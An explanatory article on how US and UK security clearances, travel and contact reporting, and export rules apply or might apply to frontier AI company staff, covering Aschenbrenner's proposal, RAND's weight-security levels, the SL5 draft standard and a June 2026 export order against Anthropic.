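# Security clearances and foreign-travel reporting for frontier AI staff in Western countries

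## What a security clearance demands of the person who holds it

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may receive classified information, up to a stated level. Soldiers, diplomats, intelligence officers and employees of defense contractors hold clearances, and in exchange they must report parts of their private lives to the government, including foreign holidays, close friendships with foreigners, unpaid debts and, at the highest level, marriage. Since 2024, several officials, researchers and investors have proposed similar vetting for staff at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their main worry is espionage. An employee who works for a foreign state, or whom a foreign state can pressure, might copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and anyone who has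 the weights can run the model. However, these companies recruit worldwide, and many of their researchers have parents in the countries whose spies the vetting would be meant to keep out.

Most employees of frontier AI companies hold no clearance, because they do no classified work. People who want to vet them often have in mind the American rules for defense secrets. Those rules are stricter about citizenship than outsiders tend to expect and, for most contractors, less strict about travel.

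### From sponsorship to continuous vetting

In the United States, Part 117 of Title 32 in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations) bars a contractor's employees from seeing classified information until the company itself has a clearance, usually called a facility clearance. A government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor the company, and can do so only for work that involves classified information. The company must be organized under American law and located on American territory, so Google DeepMind's London headquarters could not qualify. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official who runs its program against insiders who misuse their access must all hold clearances. Too much foreign influence can disqualify the company unless it agrees to measures that keep the foreign owners away from classified matters.

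Under the same rule, a company may request clearances only for the smallest number of employees that its classified work needs, and may not build up "a cache of cleared employees". A frontier AI company therefore could not clear its whole research staff as a precaution today without a classified contract to support the request.

The Director of National Intelligence sets clearance policy for all agencies as Security Executive Agent, according to a briefing from the director's office on *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*. The agencies decide individual cases. For most contractors, the deciding agency is the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, which has also used the name Department of War since 2025.

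Officials mark information Confidential if its release could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. The Department of Energy has its own clearances, L and Q, for access to nuclear secrets. Access to some information is restricted further, as with sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which comes from intelligence sources and methods, and special access programs. A Top Secret clearance alone does not give access to these compartments, because a separate authority decides who may have access to each one.

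RAND, a research organization, describes up to six steps in vetting a person: a job offer with sponsorship, a questionnaire, a first screening that may produce an interim clearance, a background investigation, a decision, and enrollment in continuous vetting. The questionnaire, Standard Form 86, covers past addresses and employers, relatives, foreign contacts and foreign travel. The company's security officer may use it only to check that it is complete. Investigators run automated record checks and hold interviews when the clearance level or something in the person's file makes them necessary, and some agencies add a polygraph. Confidential, Secret and L share one tier of investigation, and Top Secret, Q and SCI share another. The employee also signs a nondisclosure agreement before seeing anything classified.

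Officials called adjudicators then weigh the file against Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which lists 13 grounds for concern, including debt, alcohol, drugs, crime, psychological conditions, misuse of computers and dishonesty. Adjudicators consider the "whole person", so an old or minor lapse may not disqualify an applicant, although a single ground can be enough to refuse a clearance. They must also resolve any doubt in favor of national security, so an applicant can be refused without having done anything wrong.

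Guideline B, foreign influence, matters most for AI researchers. A relative abroad does not by itself disqualify an applicant, but the tie is a concern if it creates a heightened risk of pressure, inducement or exploitation. Adjudicators consider whether the relative's country is known to target Americans for their secrets, so a mother in Beijing raises far more concern than a mother in Toronto. Factors that can help the applicant include deep and long-standing ties to the United States, contact too casual to carry risk, and prompt compliance with reporting rules. Under Guideline C, foreign preference, a second citizenship does not disqualify an American unless it conflicts with US interests or the person tried to hide it.

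Until recently the government reinvestigated each holder every few years. DCSA (2026) announced in May that it would end these reinvestigations for contractors, who instead update their questionnaire every five years whatever their clearance level. They stopped at the end of June, with a few exceptions, according to the government's progress report *Personnel Vetting QPR (FY26 Q3)* (2026). Continuous vetting has replaced them, using automated checks of criminal, financial and other records that raise an alert when something changes. Jamison (2026) reported in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that about 948,000 contractor employees are in the system. The Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in a single quarter, at an average of 13 days each, and rated 92 percent of them low risk and 2 percent high. Contractors complain that unresolved alerts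 have stopped employees from moving to new programs, which would affect an AI company that often moves researchers between projects.

### Why a foreign researcher cannot simply apply

Only US citizens can hold a US security clearance. ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens* traces the requirement to Executive Order 12968, which covers access to classified information. Permanent residents (green card holders) and people on work visas are ineligible, however long they have lived in the country.

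The one narrow way around this is the limited access authorization. The contractor rule reserves it for "rare circumstances" in which a foreigner has unusual skills urgently needed for a specific government contract and no cleared or clearable American is readily available. It allows access only up to Secret and excludes intelligence information, information on protecting communications, and nuclear-weapons data. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, it covers one program and ends when the program ends. The company must first obtain an export license or a written decision that the government may disclose the information, and must supply a technology control plan, its written rules on which employees may access controlled technology. The applicant then undergoes the deeper investigation normally used for Top Secret.

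A frontier AI company might well argue that its best foreign researchers have the unusual skills required. The harder condition is that the authorization covers only information that US officials have judged releasable to the researcher's own country. A British or Canadian researcher could plausibly meet it, but a Chinese citizen almost never could, since the information is mostly what the US government wants to keep from China.

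### What the holder has to report

Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3), in force since June 2017, sets the duties a person has after being cleared. The contractor rule, *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements* in the eCFR, makes it binding on companies and their cleared employees. People whose clearance is still in process must also report, according to *SEAD-3 Reporting Requirements & Standard Practice Procedures*, training slides by Exum and McEllen that summarize the Defense Department's guidance to industry.

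Reporting foreign travel is the broadest duty. Under SEAD 3, a holder must submit an itinerary for every private trip abroad and normally get approval before leaving. The exceptions are minor. Travel to Puerto Rico and other US territories does not count as foreign. An unplanned day trip to Canada or Mexico needs only a report within five business days of return, and in an emergency the traveler may tell a supervisor orally and file the details later. The Defense Department also interprets "private" broadly. According to Exum and McEllen, it defines official travel as travel in direct support of a US government contract, and all other travel is unofficial. A cleared researcher whose company sends her to a machine-learning conference in Vienna for its own commercial purposes would therefore have to report the trip.

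Whether clearance holders must report a contact depends on the nature of the relationship. They must report any private contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service, and any continuing tie to a foreign national that involves affection, intimacy or personal obligation. SEAD 3 also covers any contact that involves an "exchange of personal information". That phrase could cover many conversations at a conference, but the Defense Department applies it only when the holder knows the other person's name and nationality, has disclosed private information that the public could not find out, and expects the contact to recur. Holders need not report small talk with a stranger or ordinary dealings with a foreign colleague, but they must report a real friendship with one. In a laboratory where people from a dozen countries work long hours together, following the rule faithfully would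 produce many reports.

Holders of either a Secret or a Top Secret clearance must also report applying for foreign citizenship, using a foreign passport, arrests, bankruptcy, treatment for alcohol or drugs, attempts to draw classified information out of them, and approaches from journalists seeking it. According to the table in DCSA's *SEAD 3 Industry Reporting Desktop Aid*, Top Secret holders must in addition report foreign bank accounts, property and business interests, voting in a foreign election, adopting a foreign child, marriage, moving in with a partner, and a foreign roommate who stays more than 30 days. They must also report any unusual gain of $10,000 or more. An AI researcher with stock options might often gain that much, though the security officer would have to decide whether a sale of employer shares is "unusual".

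Holders must also report on each other. SEAD 3 lists as reportable a colleague's unexplained wealth, heavy drinking, unwillingness to follow rules, and apparent mental health problems that might affect their handling of secrets.

### A visit to parents in China

Suppose a researcher came to the United States from China as a student, became a citizen, and now holds a Secret clearance at an AI company with a classified defense contract. She wants to spend two weeks visiting her parents, who are Chinese citizens and live in Chengdu.

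The government already knows about her parents because she named them on her questionnaire, and adjudicators considered them under Guideline B before granting her clearance. She needs to report the relationship again only if it changes significantly.

Before the trip, she reports her plans to her company's security officer. DCSA's *SEAD 3 Job Aid*, a checklist for such trips, lists the information she provides: her complete itinerary with dates and carriers, her passport data, the names of any foreign nationals traveling with her, an emergency contact, and the foreign citizens, companies or officials she plans to meet, with the reason for each meeting. These contacts include her parents and any old classmates she has arranged to see.

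The security officer enters the trip in the Defense Department's personnel system and checks whether the destination appears in the Director of National Intelligence's annual threat assessment. China does, so the officer arranges a briefing with a DCSA counterintelligence agent. The officer also passes on the State Department's travel advice and a tip sheet on safe travel.

In practice, nobody in government has to approve the trip, although SEAD 3 as written calls for it. According to Exum and McEllen, the Defense Department treats a contractor employee's trip as approved once she has given notice and an itinerary, the company has reported the trip, and she has received the tip sheet and any briefing she needs. The government may not learn of the trip until it is over, because companies that use DCSA's bulk-upload tool may report trips at intervals of up to 30 days, according to the agency's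 *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*. The department had delayed travel reporting until August 2022 because of the burden on more than a million cleared employees at 12,000 facilities. A proposal for "clearance-style travel approval" for AI staff would therefore be stricter than the system that covers most cleared contractors, which requires notice and any necessary briefing but not individual approval.

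A researcher with access to SCI or a special program may face additional rules from the agency that runs it. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the civilian nuclear regulator, cleared staff and contractors must report every private trip abroad at least five days ahead and receive authorization, according to the NRC's *Required Reporting for Clearance Holders*. They must also report parents, siblings, spouses or children who live in a country with interests adverse to those of the United States. Under SEAD 3, any agency head may refuse a trip that poses an unacceptable risk if the agency cannot reasonably ensure the safety of the traveler or the classified information.

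Within five business days of returning, the researcher reports any departure from her itinerary. She also reports unplanned contacts, trouble with customs or police, and anything odd, such as a friendly stranger who asked many questions about her work. If she met or suspects she met an intelligence officer, a DCSA agent debriefs her.

Suppose she goes without telling anyone. John V. Berry, a lawyer who represents clearance holders, writes for ClearanceJobs that a forgotten report is often manageable if the employee promptly corrects it, and that most trips are no great security concern in themselves. Her position is worse if she says nothing and the government learns of the trip from continuous vetting or passport data, because it can then treat the omission as a question of honesty under Guideline E, personal conduct. Even if the visit to Chengdu was harmless, failing to report foreign ties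 is itself a ground for concern under SEAD 4, while prompt reporting counts in her favor. Lying about the trip on a later questionnaire could also be a crime, since federal law punishes false statements to the government.

If an agency refuses a clearance holder's foreign trip and she goes anyway, SEAD 3 allows "administrative action", up to the loss of her clearance. If the government suspends or revokes the clearance, her company must immediately cut off her access to classified information. She can contest a revocation through the review procedures of Executive Order 12968. If she loses, and her job consists of classified work, she will probably lose the job too.

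No border officer stops her at the airport, however. SEAD 3 sets a condition of access: she may see secrets as long as she keeps the rules, and the penalty for breaking them is that she stops seeing secrets. An exit ban works differently. There a state forbids a person to leave the country, officials can turn her back at the border or hold her passport, and she cannot free herself by resigning. The American rules leave that way out open. The contractor rule even provides for an employee who no longer wants access, whose company simply reports the decision and the reason for it. (The US government does have a separate power over passports. In *Haig v. Agee*, in 1981, the Supreme Court let the State Department revoke the passport of a former CIA officer who was exposing agents abroad. That power does not depend on a clearance.)

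The distinction is real, but how reassuring it is depends on how many jobs carry the condition. A defense engineer who gives up a clearance can look for civilian work. If every frontier AI company imposed the same terms on all its researchers, a researcher who resigned to see their parents would have to leave the field.

Most of these duties end when access ends. SEAD 3 applies to people who have access to classified information or hold a sensitive position, so a former contractor employee no longer has to report her foreign travel. Her promise to protect what she learned lasts for life, and her old company must still report adverse information it learns about her after she leaves. Former employees of intelligence agencies have additional duties. FAS's *Former Intelligence Employees Must Report Foreign Jobs* describes a law that required those with SCI access to report any work for a foreign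 government for up to two years after they left. Congress tightened that law in 2022 and added a 30-month ban on much of this work for people in certain intelligence posts.

### How British vetting differs

The United Kingdom also requires an employer to sponsor the applicant, and a company that holds secret material on its own premises needs a facility clearance. United Kingdom Security Vetting, a central body, handles most cases. The Baseline Personnel Security Standard, which sits below the formal clearances, is a check of identity, right to work, job history and unspent convictions that employers carry out themselves. The formal clearances, from lowest to highest, are the Counter-Terrorist Check, Security Check for regular access to Secret material, and Developed Vetting for regular access to Top Secret. Security Check draws on criminal, credit and Security Service records. Developed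 Vetting adds a long interview, a close review of the applicant's finances, and conversations with people who know them.

British clearances depend primarily on residence, whereas American ones depend primarily on citizenship. Applicants normally need about three years in the UK for a Counter-Terrorist Check, five for Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting, because vetters rely on records that build up only while someone lives there. Departments have some discretion over gaps. Security Check does not generally require British citizenship, although the intelligence agencies insist on it and other departments reserve certain posts for British nationals. An Indian researcher who has spent six years in London can therefore in principle hold a clearance for Secret material, while a colleague with a green card and six years in San Francisco cannot. A British citizen who has just returned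 from a decade in California may have trouble meeting the residence requirement.

### Staff who hold no clearance

These travel and contact duties do not apply to the typical employee of a frontier AI company. SEAD 3 also covers people in "sensitive positions", who could seriously harm national security whether or not they have access to classified information. But those positions are within a government agency or in support of one, and a researcher who trains a commercial model does not hold one.

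The main existing rule that affects uncleared staff comes from export law. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Showing such a colleague a controlled design on a screen in San Francisco, or explaining it aloud, can be enough. If the company would need a license to send the technology to the colleague's country, it needs one before sharing it with the colleague. Published research falls outside these controls.

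U.S. export-control law defines a foreign person as someone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident, or a protected refugee or asylee. A Chinese citizen with a green card can therefore work with export-controlled technology without a license, but cannot hold even a Confidential clearance. A Chinese citizen on a work visa may need a license for the same technology. The Commerce Department goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so it treats a researcher who was born in Shanghai and became Canadian as Canadian.

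Deemed-export rules depend on the technology and a person's legal status, not on the person's character, debts or family. They do not require staff to report travel, so an employee can holiday in Chengdu without telling her employer or the government. She may commit an ordinary export violation, however, if she takes a laptop containing controlled files.

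## The 2024 call to clear the staff of AI laboratories

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting that companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work, by about 2027. He expected superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, soon afterwards. People in Silicon Valley had talked for years about a government AI program on the scale of the Manhattan Project. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Aschenbrenner's essays brought the idea into the mainstream. In his chapter on security, *Lock Down the Labs*, he called for the labs' researchers to have security clearances.

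### Aschenbrenner's argument

The argument has six steps:

1. A finished AI model is a file, and whoever copies the file has the model.
2. The research secrets behind the model are worth as much to a rival as a computing cluster ten or more times larger.
3. Once China and other states grasp this, their intelligence services will make stealing both a top priority.
4. AI companies cannot withstand such an effort, and competition discourages each of them from paying for better security.
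5. Only a government has the legal powers and the experience to protect secrets of this kind.
6. The government should therefore help to vet and clear the staff, who should work in isolated and guarded places.

Aschenbrenner conceded that a thief would gain little from the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. He worried about the theft of a later model that could do AI research by itself. A country that stole such a model could immediately set copies to work on its successor, and the United States would lose its lead even if that country had been far behind.

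The research secrets are techniques for training and running models. Aschenbrenner estimated that better techniques make computing about three times more efficient each year. He thought the secrets American companies would discover on the way to AGI could be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times more computing power, or two to four years of progress at that rate. He also thought these secrets needed protection sooner than model weights did, because the companies were already inventing the methods that AGI would use.

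The fourth step in Aschenbrenner's argument is a collective-action problem. A company that accepts a 10 percent slowdown for security falls behind competitors that do not. Aschenbrenner argues that the country would still gain if every company accepted the slowdown, because secret research at 90 percent speed would give it a lead that it would not have if full-speed research leaked.

He supports the fifth step by pointing to powers that companies lack, such as threatening leakers with prison, and to the expertise of the National Security Agency (NSA). He also cites an unnamed security expert who believed that China could probably steal the weights even after a crash program by the companies, and that only something like a government project would reduce the odds to single digits. Much of his argument for going beyond better security to clearances depends on this one person's estimate.

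Aschenbrenner wants "extreme" vetting, clearances, regular integrity tests, constant monitoring and strict separation of information between teams. All research staff would work in a SCIF (Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility), a workplace built to keep conversations and electronic signals from escaping. He is less consistent about how many people need these measures. Thousands had access to the most important secrets, he wrote, but perhaps only dozens at each company needed the details of any one breakthrough. He thought a company could vet and monitor those few, yet his SCIF rule would cover everyone in research.

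Aschenbrenner does not propose rules on travel reporting, foreign contacts or nationality. He wants "substantially reduced freedoms to leave", but does not explain whether he means leaving the building, the employer or the country. A US clearance would nevertheless impose such rules, through SEAD 3 and the citizenship requirement. Under current law, his proposal would shut almost every non-citizen out of research at American frontier companies, a consequence he does not discuss.

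### RAND's five security levels

For the details, Aschenbrenner recommended one public guide, *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND (2024) had just published. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND offers the levels as benchmarks and does not claim that companies must comply with them.

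SL1, which should stop amateurs, consists mostly of technical basics such as encryption, access controls and multifactor authentication. Its only personnel security measure is basic security training for new employees. SL2, which should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets, adds regular training for everyone, monitoring software on devices, and drills in which the security team sends staff fake phishing messages. Neither level is designed to stop insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest remaining risks at SL2.

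Vetting begins at SL3, which should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The company checks the background of every employee, and every six months it screens those who have access to weights or other sensitive systems. It lets at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface that restricts how much data comes out, at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies.

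SL4 is meant to stop the ordinary operations of leading intelligence services. It puts everyone with access to the company's internal network under an insider-threat program like those US agencies use to protect classified information. People with direct access to weights are subject to a program comparable to the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military applies to those who handle nuclear weapons. RAND would include some monitoring of these employees and, if possible, support from counterintelligence agencies. It also suggests occasional integrity tests, but admits that nobody knows how well they predict misconduct.

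At SL5, which should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, nobody may work alone with the weights. Senior officials and people who handle sensitive material receive physical protection and counterintelligence support to make them harder to threaten. Systems holding the weights need the same level of protection as Top Secret intelligence, but the government does not have to accredit them. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024 and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

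None of the five levels requires staff to hold government clearances or to report foreign travel or foreign contacts, and none restricts staff by nationality. RAND treats travel as a danger to devices, because airport officials or intruders in a hotel room can copy a laptop's contents. RAND's experts mostly agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed sharply about the two highest, especially over measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture.

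### A clearance issued by the company

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, set out to turn RAND's highest security level, SL5, into requirements that companies could follow. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of these requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. They want frontier AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and up to $1 billion. They thank security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI for contributing, but note that this does not imply endorsement.

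The draft gives every position in the company one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for people entrusted with the weights. All employees fill in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government questionnaire for clearances, and the company checks the answers against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. It also interviews the employee and their references at SenL-4 and SenL-5. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only SenL-5 holders may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times.

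The conditions of access become stricter with each level. From SenL-3, employees must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From SenL-4, they must also give notice of travel. SenL-5 adds restrictions that continue after they leave the company. The travel rule is weaker than what SEAD 3 formally requires, but close to what the Defense Department asks of contractors in practice.

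Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest version of a government clearance that a private company can feasibly run, and they doubt that it is strong enough. Because a company cannot search intelligence files for an applicant's name, they leave open whether SL5 needs government involvement, perhaps through classified contracts or new legislation. They have not decided how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard. They also don't know how much monitoring the privacy laws of California and Illinois would permit, which is a serious gap because so many of the companies are in California.

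| | Situational Awareness | RAND | Thiergart and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | All research staff, and staff at data centers | All employees from SL3, with stricter checks for access to weights | Every position, in five levels |
| Who does the vetting | The government, or companies with its help | The company, with counterintelligence support at SL4 if possible | The company; a government role remains undecided |
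| Foreign travel | Not mentioned | No reporting duty | Notice of travel from SenL-4 |
| Foreign contacts | Not mentioned | No reporting duty | Reports from SenL-3 |
| Nationality | Not mentioned, but a US clearance requires citizenship | No rule | Screening of non-US citizens undecided |

RAND itself raised travel restrictions later, when its researchers turned from protecting weights to protecting research secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes five parallel levels for protecting such secrets. Its examples of measures at the top two levels include vetting to government standards and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Travel restrictions make more sense for research secrets than for weights because a researcher can carry a training technique abroad in her head but cannot memorize several terabytes of weights.

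### How long a stolen secret stays useful

Clearances are slow and permanent, so they make the most sense for secrets that keep their value. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that research secrets have no standard lifetime. Some give a company an advantage for weeks and others for years. A secret loses its value when a better technique replaces it or when a rival discovers it independently. A thief also needs enough computing power, data and engineers to use it.

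In 2024 Aschenbrenner named reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, among the methods that could take AI past the limits of its training data. He argued that China would be stuck without such breakthroughs. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a competitive reasoning model and an account of its method four months later, in January 2025. A clearance does not protect an idea that competitors can infer from the product, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list the concept of reasoning models among the ideas that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. They credit DeepSeek's success at least partly to its own algorithmic innovations.

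One example cannot settle the matter, since the techniques that might stay secret for years are the ones outsiders fail to notice. Aschenbrenner can also answer that even a short lead would matter greatly once AI systems do most AI research. He argues that a lead of one or two years, unlike a lead of one or two months, would leave time to make superintelligence safe. Thiergart and colleagues likewise design their standard mainly for a company approaching fully automated AI research. The argument is strong for such a company but much weaker for one whose rivals can match each new model within months.

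*Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that security strong enough to stop states would greatly slow research, including safety research. Aschenbrenner's comparison of 90 percent with nothing assumes that everything leaks without strict security and that nothing leaks with it. If half of a company's progress leaks today and strict vetting would cut that share to 30 percent, a 10 percent slowdown would leave the company with 63 percent of its present rate of progress to itself, up from 50. A 30 percent slowdown would leave it with 49 percent, slightly less than without the vetting. These figures are invented. The case for clearances depends on the real ones, which nobody has published.

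### People or networks

RAND asked its experts how likely various attacks were to help a thief get the model weights of a company with only basic security. They gave bribery or extortion a 60 to 80 percent chance of success when used by criminal groups or in ordinary operations by leading states, and more than 80 percent in a state's highest-priority operations. They gave criminal groups at most a 20 percent chance of succeeding by placing a trained agent among the job applicants, compared with 40 to 60 percent for ordinary state operations and more than 80 percent for the highest-priority ones. These estimates are rough averages of opinions that varied widely, and they do not measure how much vetting would reduce the risk.

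Human sources are one of nine categories of attack in RAND's list, which also includes hacking, break-ins and tampering with suppliers' products. RAND warns that strong defenses against one category do not make up for weak defenses against another. A company could clear every researcher and still have its model weights stolen through a software flaw.

Companies can also protect model weights in a way that does not depend on trusting anyone. One of RAND's designs limits each researcher to about one gigabyte of output a month from the server that holds the model. Some frontier models exceeded 1,000 gigabytes in 2024, so a single thief would need more than 80 years to copy one. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief might need only a tenth of the file or less, which cuts the time to about eight years or less, and several employees acting together would be faster. Even so, the limit works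 equally well against a disloyal employee, a blackmailed one and a hacker who has stolen a password.

No such limit exists for what people know, and here the case for vetting is stronger. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who consistently ranked human intelligence as the most serious threat to research secrets. But much of their concern was about loyal staff who reveal too much in casual conversation, at conferences or on social occasions. Background checks do little to prevent this, although training and sharing secrets with fewer people might. Sharing less can also hinder research, because teams often need broad access to new training methods to test and improve them. Aschenbrenner's estimate of "dozens" therefore looks optimistic for at least some secrets.

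Clearing only researchers would also leave out other people with access to the building. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who believed that Chinese spies could bribe the cleaners to plug devices into laptops. Thiergart and colleagues would address this by assigning a level to every position and escorting vendors.

Vetting also creates files that foreign spies can steal. Hackers based in China broke into the US government's personnel office and obtained the clearance files of about 22 million people, a theft that both Aschenbrenner and RAND mention. Such files list debts, relatives and foreign friends, which a foreign intelligence service could use to choose whom to bribe or threaten. A company that collected a Private SF-86 from every employee would hold a smaller set of similar files.

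### Secrecy, critics and power

To clear a whole research staff, the government would first have to classify much of their work. Critics object that this would put a field of science under state secrecy. Outside researchers could not check a company's safety claims, and its own researchers could not publish without permission.

Aschenbrenner replies that the leading companies had already stopped publishing their advances, and that this secrecy kept them from American academics but not from Chinese spies. He also cites the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1940 reluctantly withheld measurements showing that graphite could be used in a reactor. German scientists, whose own measurement was faulty, turned to heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner believes doomed their atomic bomb project. The story supports keeping certain results secret, but it is weaker evidence for requiring clearances, since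 Fermi withheld his paper voluntarily. The Manhattan Project later vetted its scientists, yet Soviet spies, including Klaus Fuchs, still obtained the design of the bomb. A company can also resume publishing whenever it likes, whereas classified work stays secret until the government decides otherwise.

Another objection is that clearances would silence critics inside the companies. In the same month as Aschenbrenner's essays, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers of AI involve no crime. If the research were classified, an employee who described such a danger to a journalist could go to prison. The courts would offer little help to an employee who lost a clearance after complaining,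 because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that an outside board could not review the merits of a clearance decision.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. He says part of the reason was a memo he had sent to board members about the company's poor security, which OpenAI denies. Yet his chapter proposes no protection for internal critics. Cleared staff can take complaints to inspectors general and to the intelligence committees of Congress. RAND also wants employees to know whom to contact outside the company if they suspect illegitimate access, for example the FBI if a senior official is involved. These channels would help someone who had seen a theft or an abuse of office, but they would not let a researcher warn the public that a lawful project was dangerous.

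The broadest objection concerns power. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that he is helping to bring about the dangerous contest between nations that he describes. Once people accept that AI is a matter of national survival, extraordinary measures seem justified, and cooperation between countries becomes harder. Clearances would be one such measure, because they would let the executive branch decide who may work on the technology and would leave few people outside government able to see how it was used.

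In a later chapter, *The Project*, Aschenbrenner answers that the realistic alternative is a private chief executive in command of superintelligence, and that he would rather rely on American courts, elections and the military chain of command. This is a serious reply to anyone who trusts the companies more than the state, but it is less convincing as a defense of clearances, because courts and voters can restrain only what they know about. Clearances could also leave the chief executive in charge while making the company's work harder to see, as already happens with some defense contractors.

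### Adoption by late 2026

By late 2026 no Western government had made a clearance a general condition of working at a frontier AI company, and proposals for company-run vetting were still largely unimplemented. The SL5 standard was a preliminary draft. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, who had also led RAND's 2024 study, proposed a national program to reach RAND's highest security level, with personnel security as one of its five parts. In July 2026 *AI Security Priorities* still listed clearance-like systems for companies outside classified programs as a possible project.

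The same agenda cites Section 1627 of the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2026 as an example of how Congress could use procurement to set security requirements, including protection against insiders, for companies that sell AI to the Defense Department. This approach is narrower because the rules would apply through a company's contracts and would not by themselves require all of its research staff to hold clearances.

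In June 2026, the US government used export controls to restrict which employees could use particular models. Those controls distinguish people by nationality. Neither Aschenbrenner nor RAND had proposed a nationality test, and the SL5 Task Force had left the question undecided.

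## The June 2026 order that shut foreign staff out of two models

Anthropic's foreign employees became an issue in court three months before they became one in export law. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 and March 3, 2026, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, head of the Defense Department, designated the company a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. The company sued.

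In a statement to the court that March, Emil Michael, the department's senior official for research and engineering, argued that Anthropic employed many foreigners to build its models, and that this increased the risk from adversaries because such employees might have to obey their home countries' intelligence laws. He was worried about staff with ties to China, whose National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. *“Fable5下架”引发AI监管“武器化”猜测*, a Chinese-language summary by Dong Jing (董静) of reporting by The Information, a technology news site, describes the filing.

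His argument is about what a foreign government could demand of an employee, whatever the employee has done. It was also a small part of a weak case. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record for the designation "slim".

The same worry came up that spring in talks about an executive order on AI, when some officials suggested limiting foreign employees' access to frontier models at American companies. The order Trump signed on June 2 contained no such limit, and set up a voluntary scheme for companies to show the government their models before release. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* says industry objections kept the limit out. Both this account and Dong's rely on The Information, and neither makes clear whether officials meant all foreign employees or only those from rival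 states.

### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. It was a version of the more capable Mythos 5, with safeguards meant to stop customers from using it for cyberattacks. Security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive took the finding to the Treasury Secretary, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

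Accounts of the next day differ. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, who had earlier overseen AI policy at the White House, wrote that officials acted reluctantly, because the company would not cooperate. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor software flaws, all already known, and it said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Rasser notes that it is unclear whether outside experts checked the finding. The dispute was over what customers could make the model do, and no one in these accounts blames a foreign employee.

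At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual license to send either model to any destination abroad or "to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order expressly included deemed exports, so it also covered foreigners inside the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

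The letter was an "is informed" notice. With such a notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, can tell a single company in confidence that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. BIS does not have to write a general rule first. Lutnick cited two legal grounds:

- **Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations** allows BIS to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.
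- **Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50** of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

Neither ground fits the order well. The military-intelligence rule applies to a short list of countries, but Lutnick's order covered the whole world. A deemed export to a British engineer in San Francisco counts as an export to Britain, which is not on the list. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls it unprecedented to require a license for every foreign person worldwide on these grounds.

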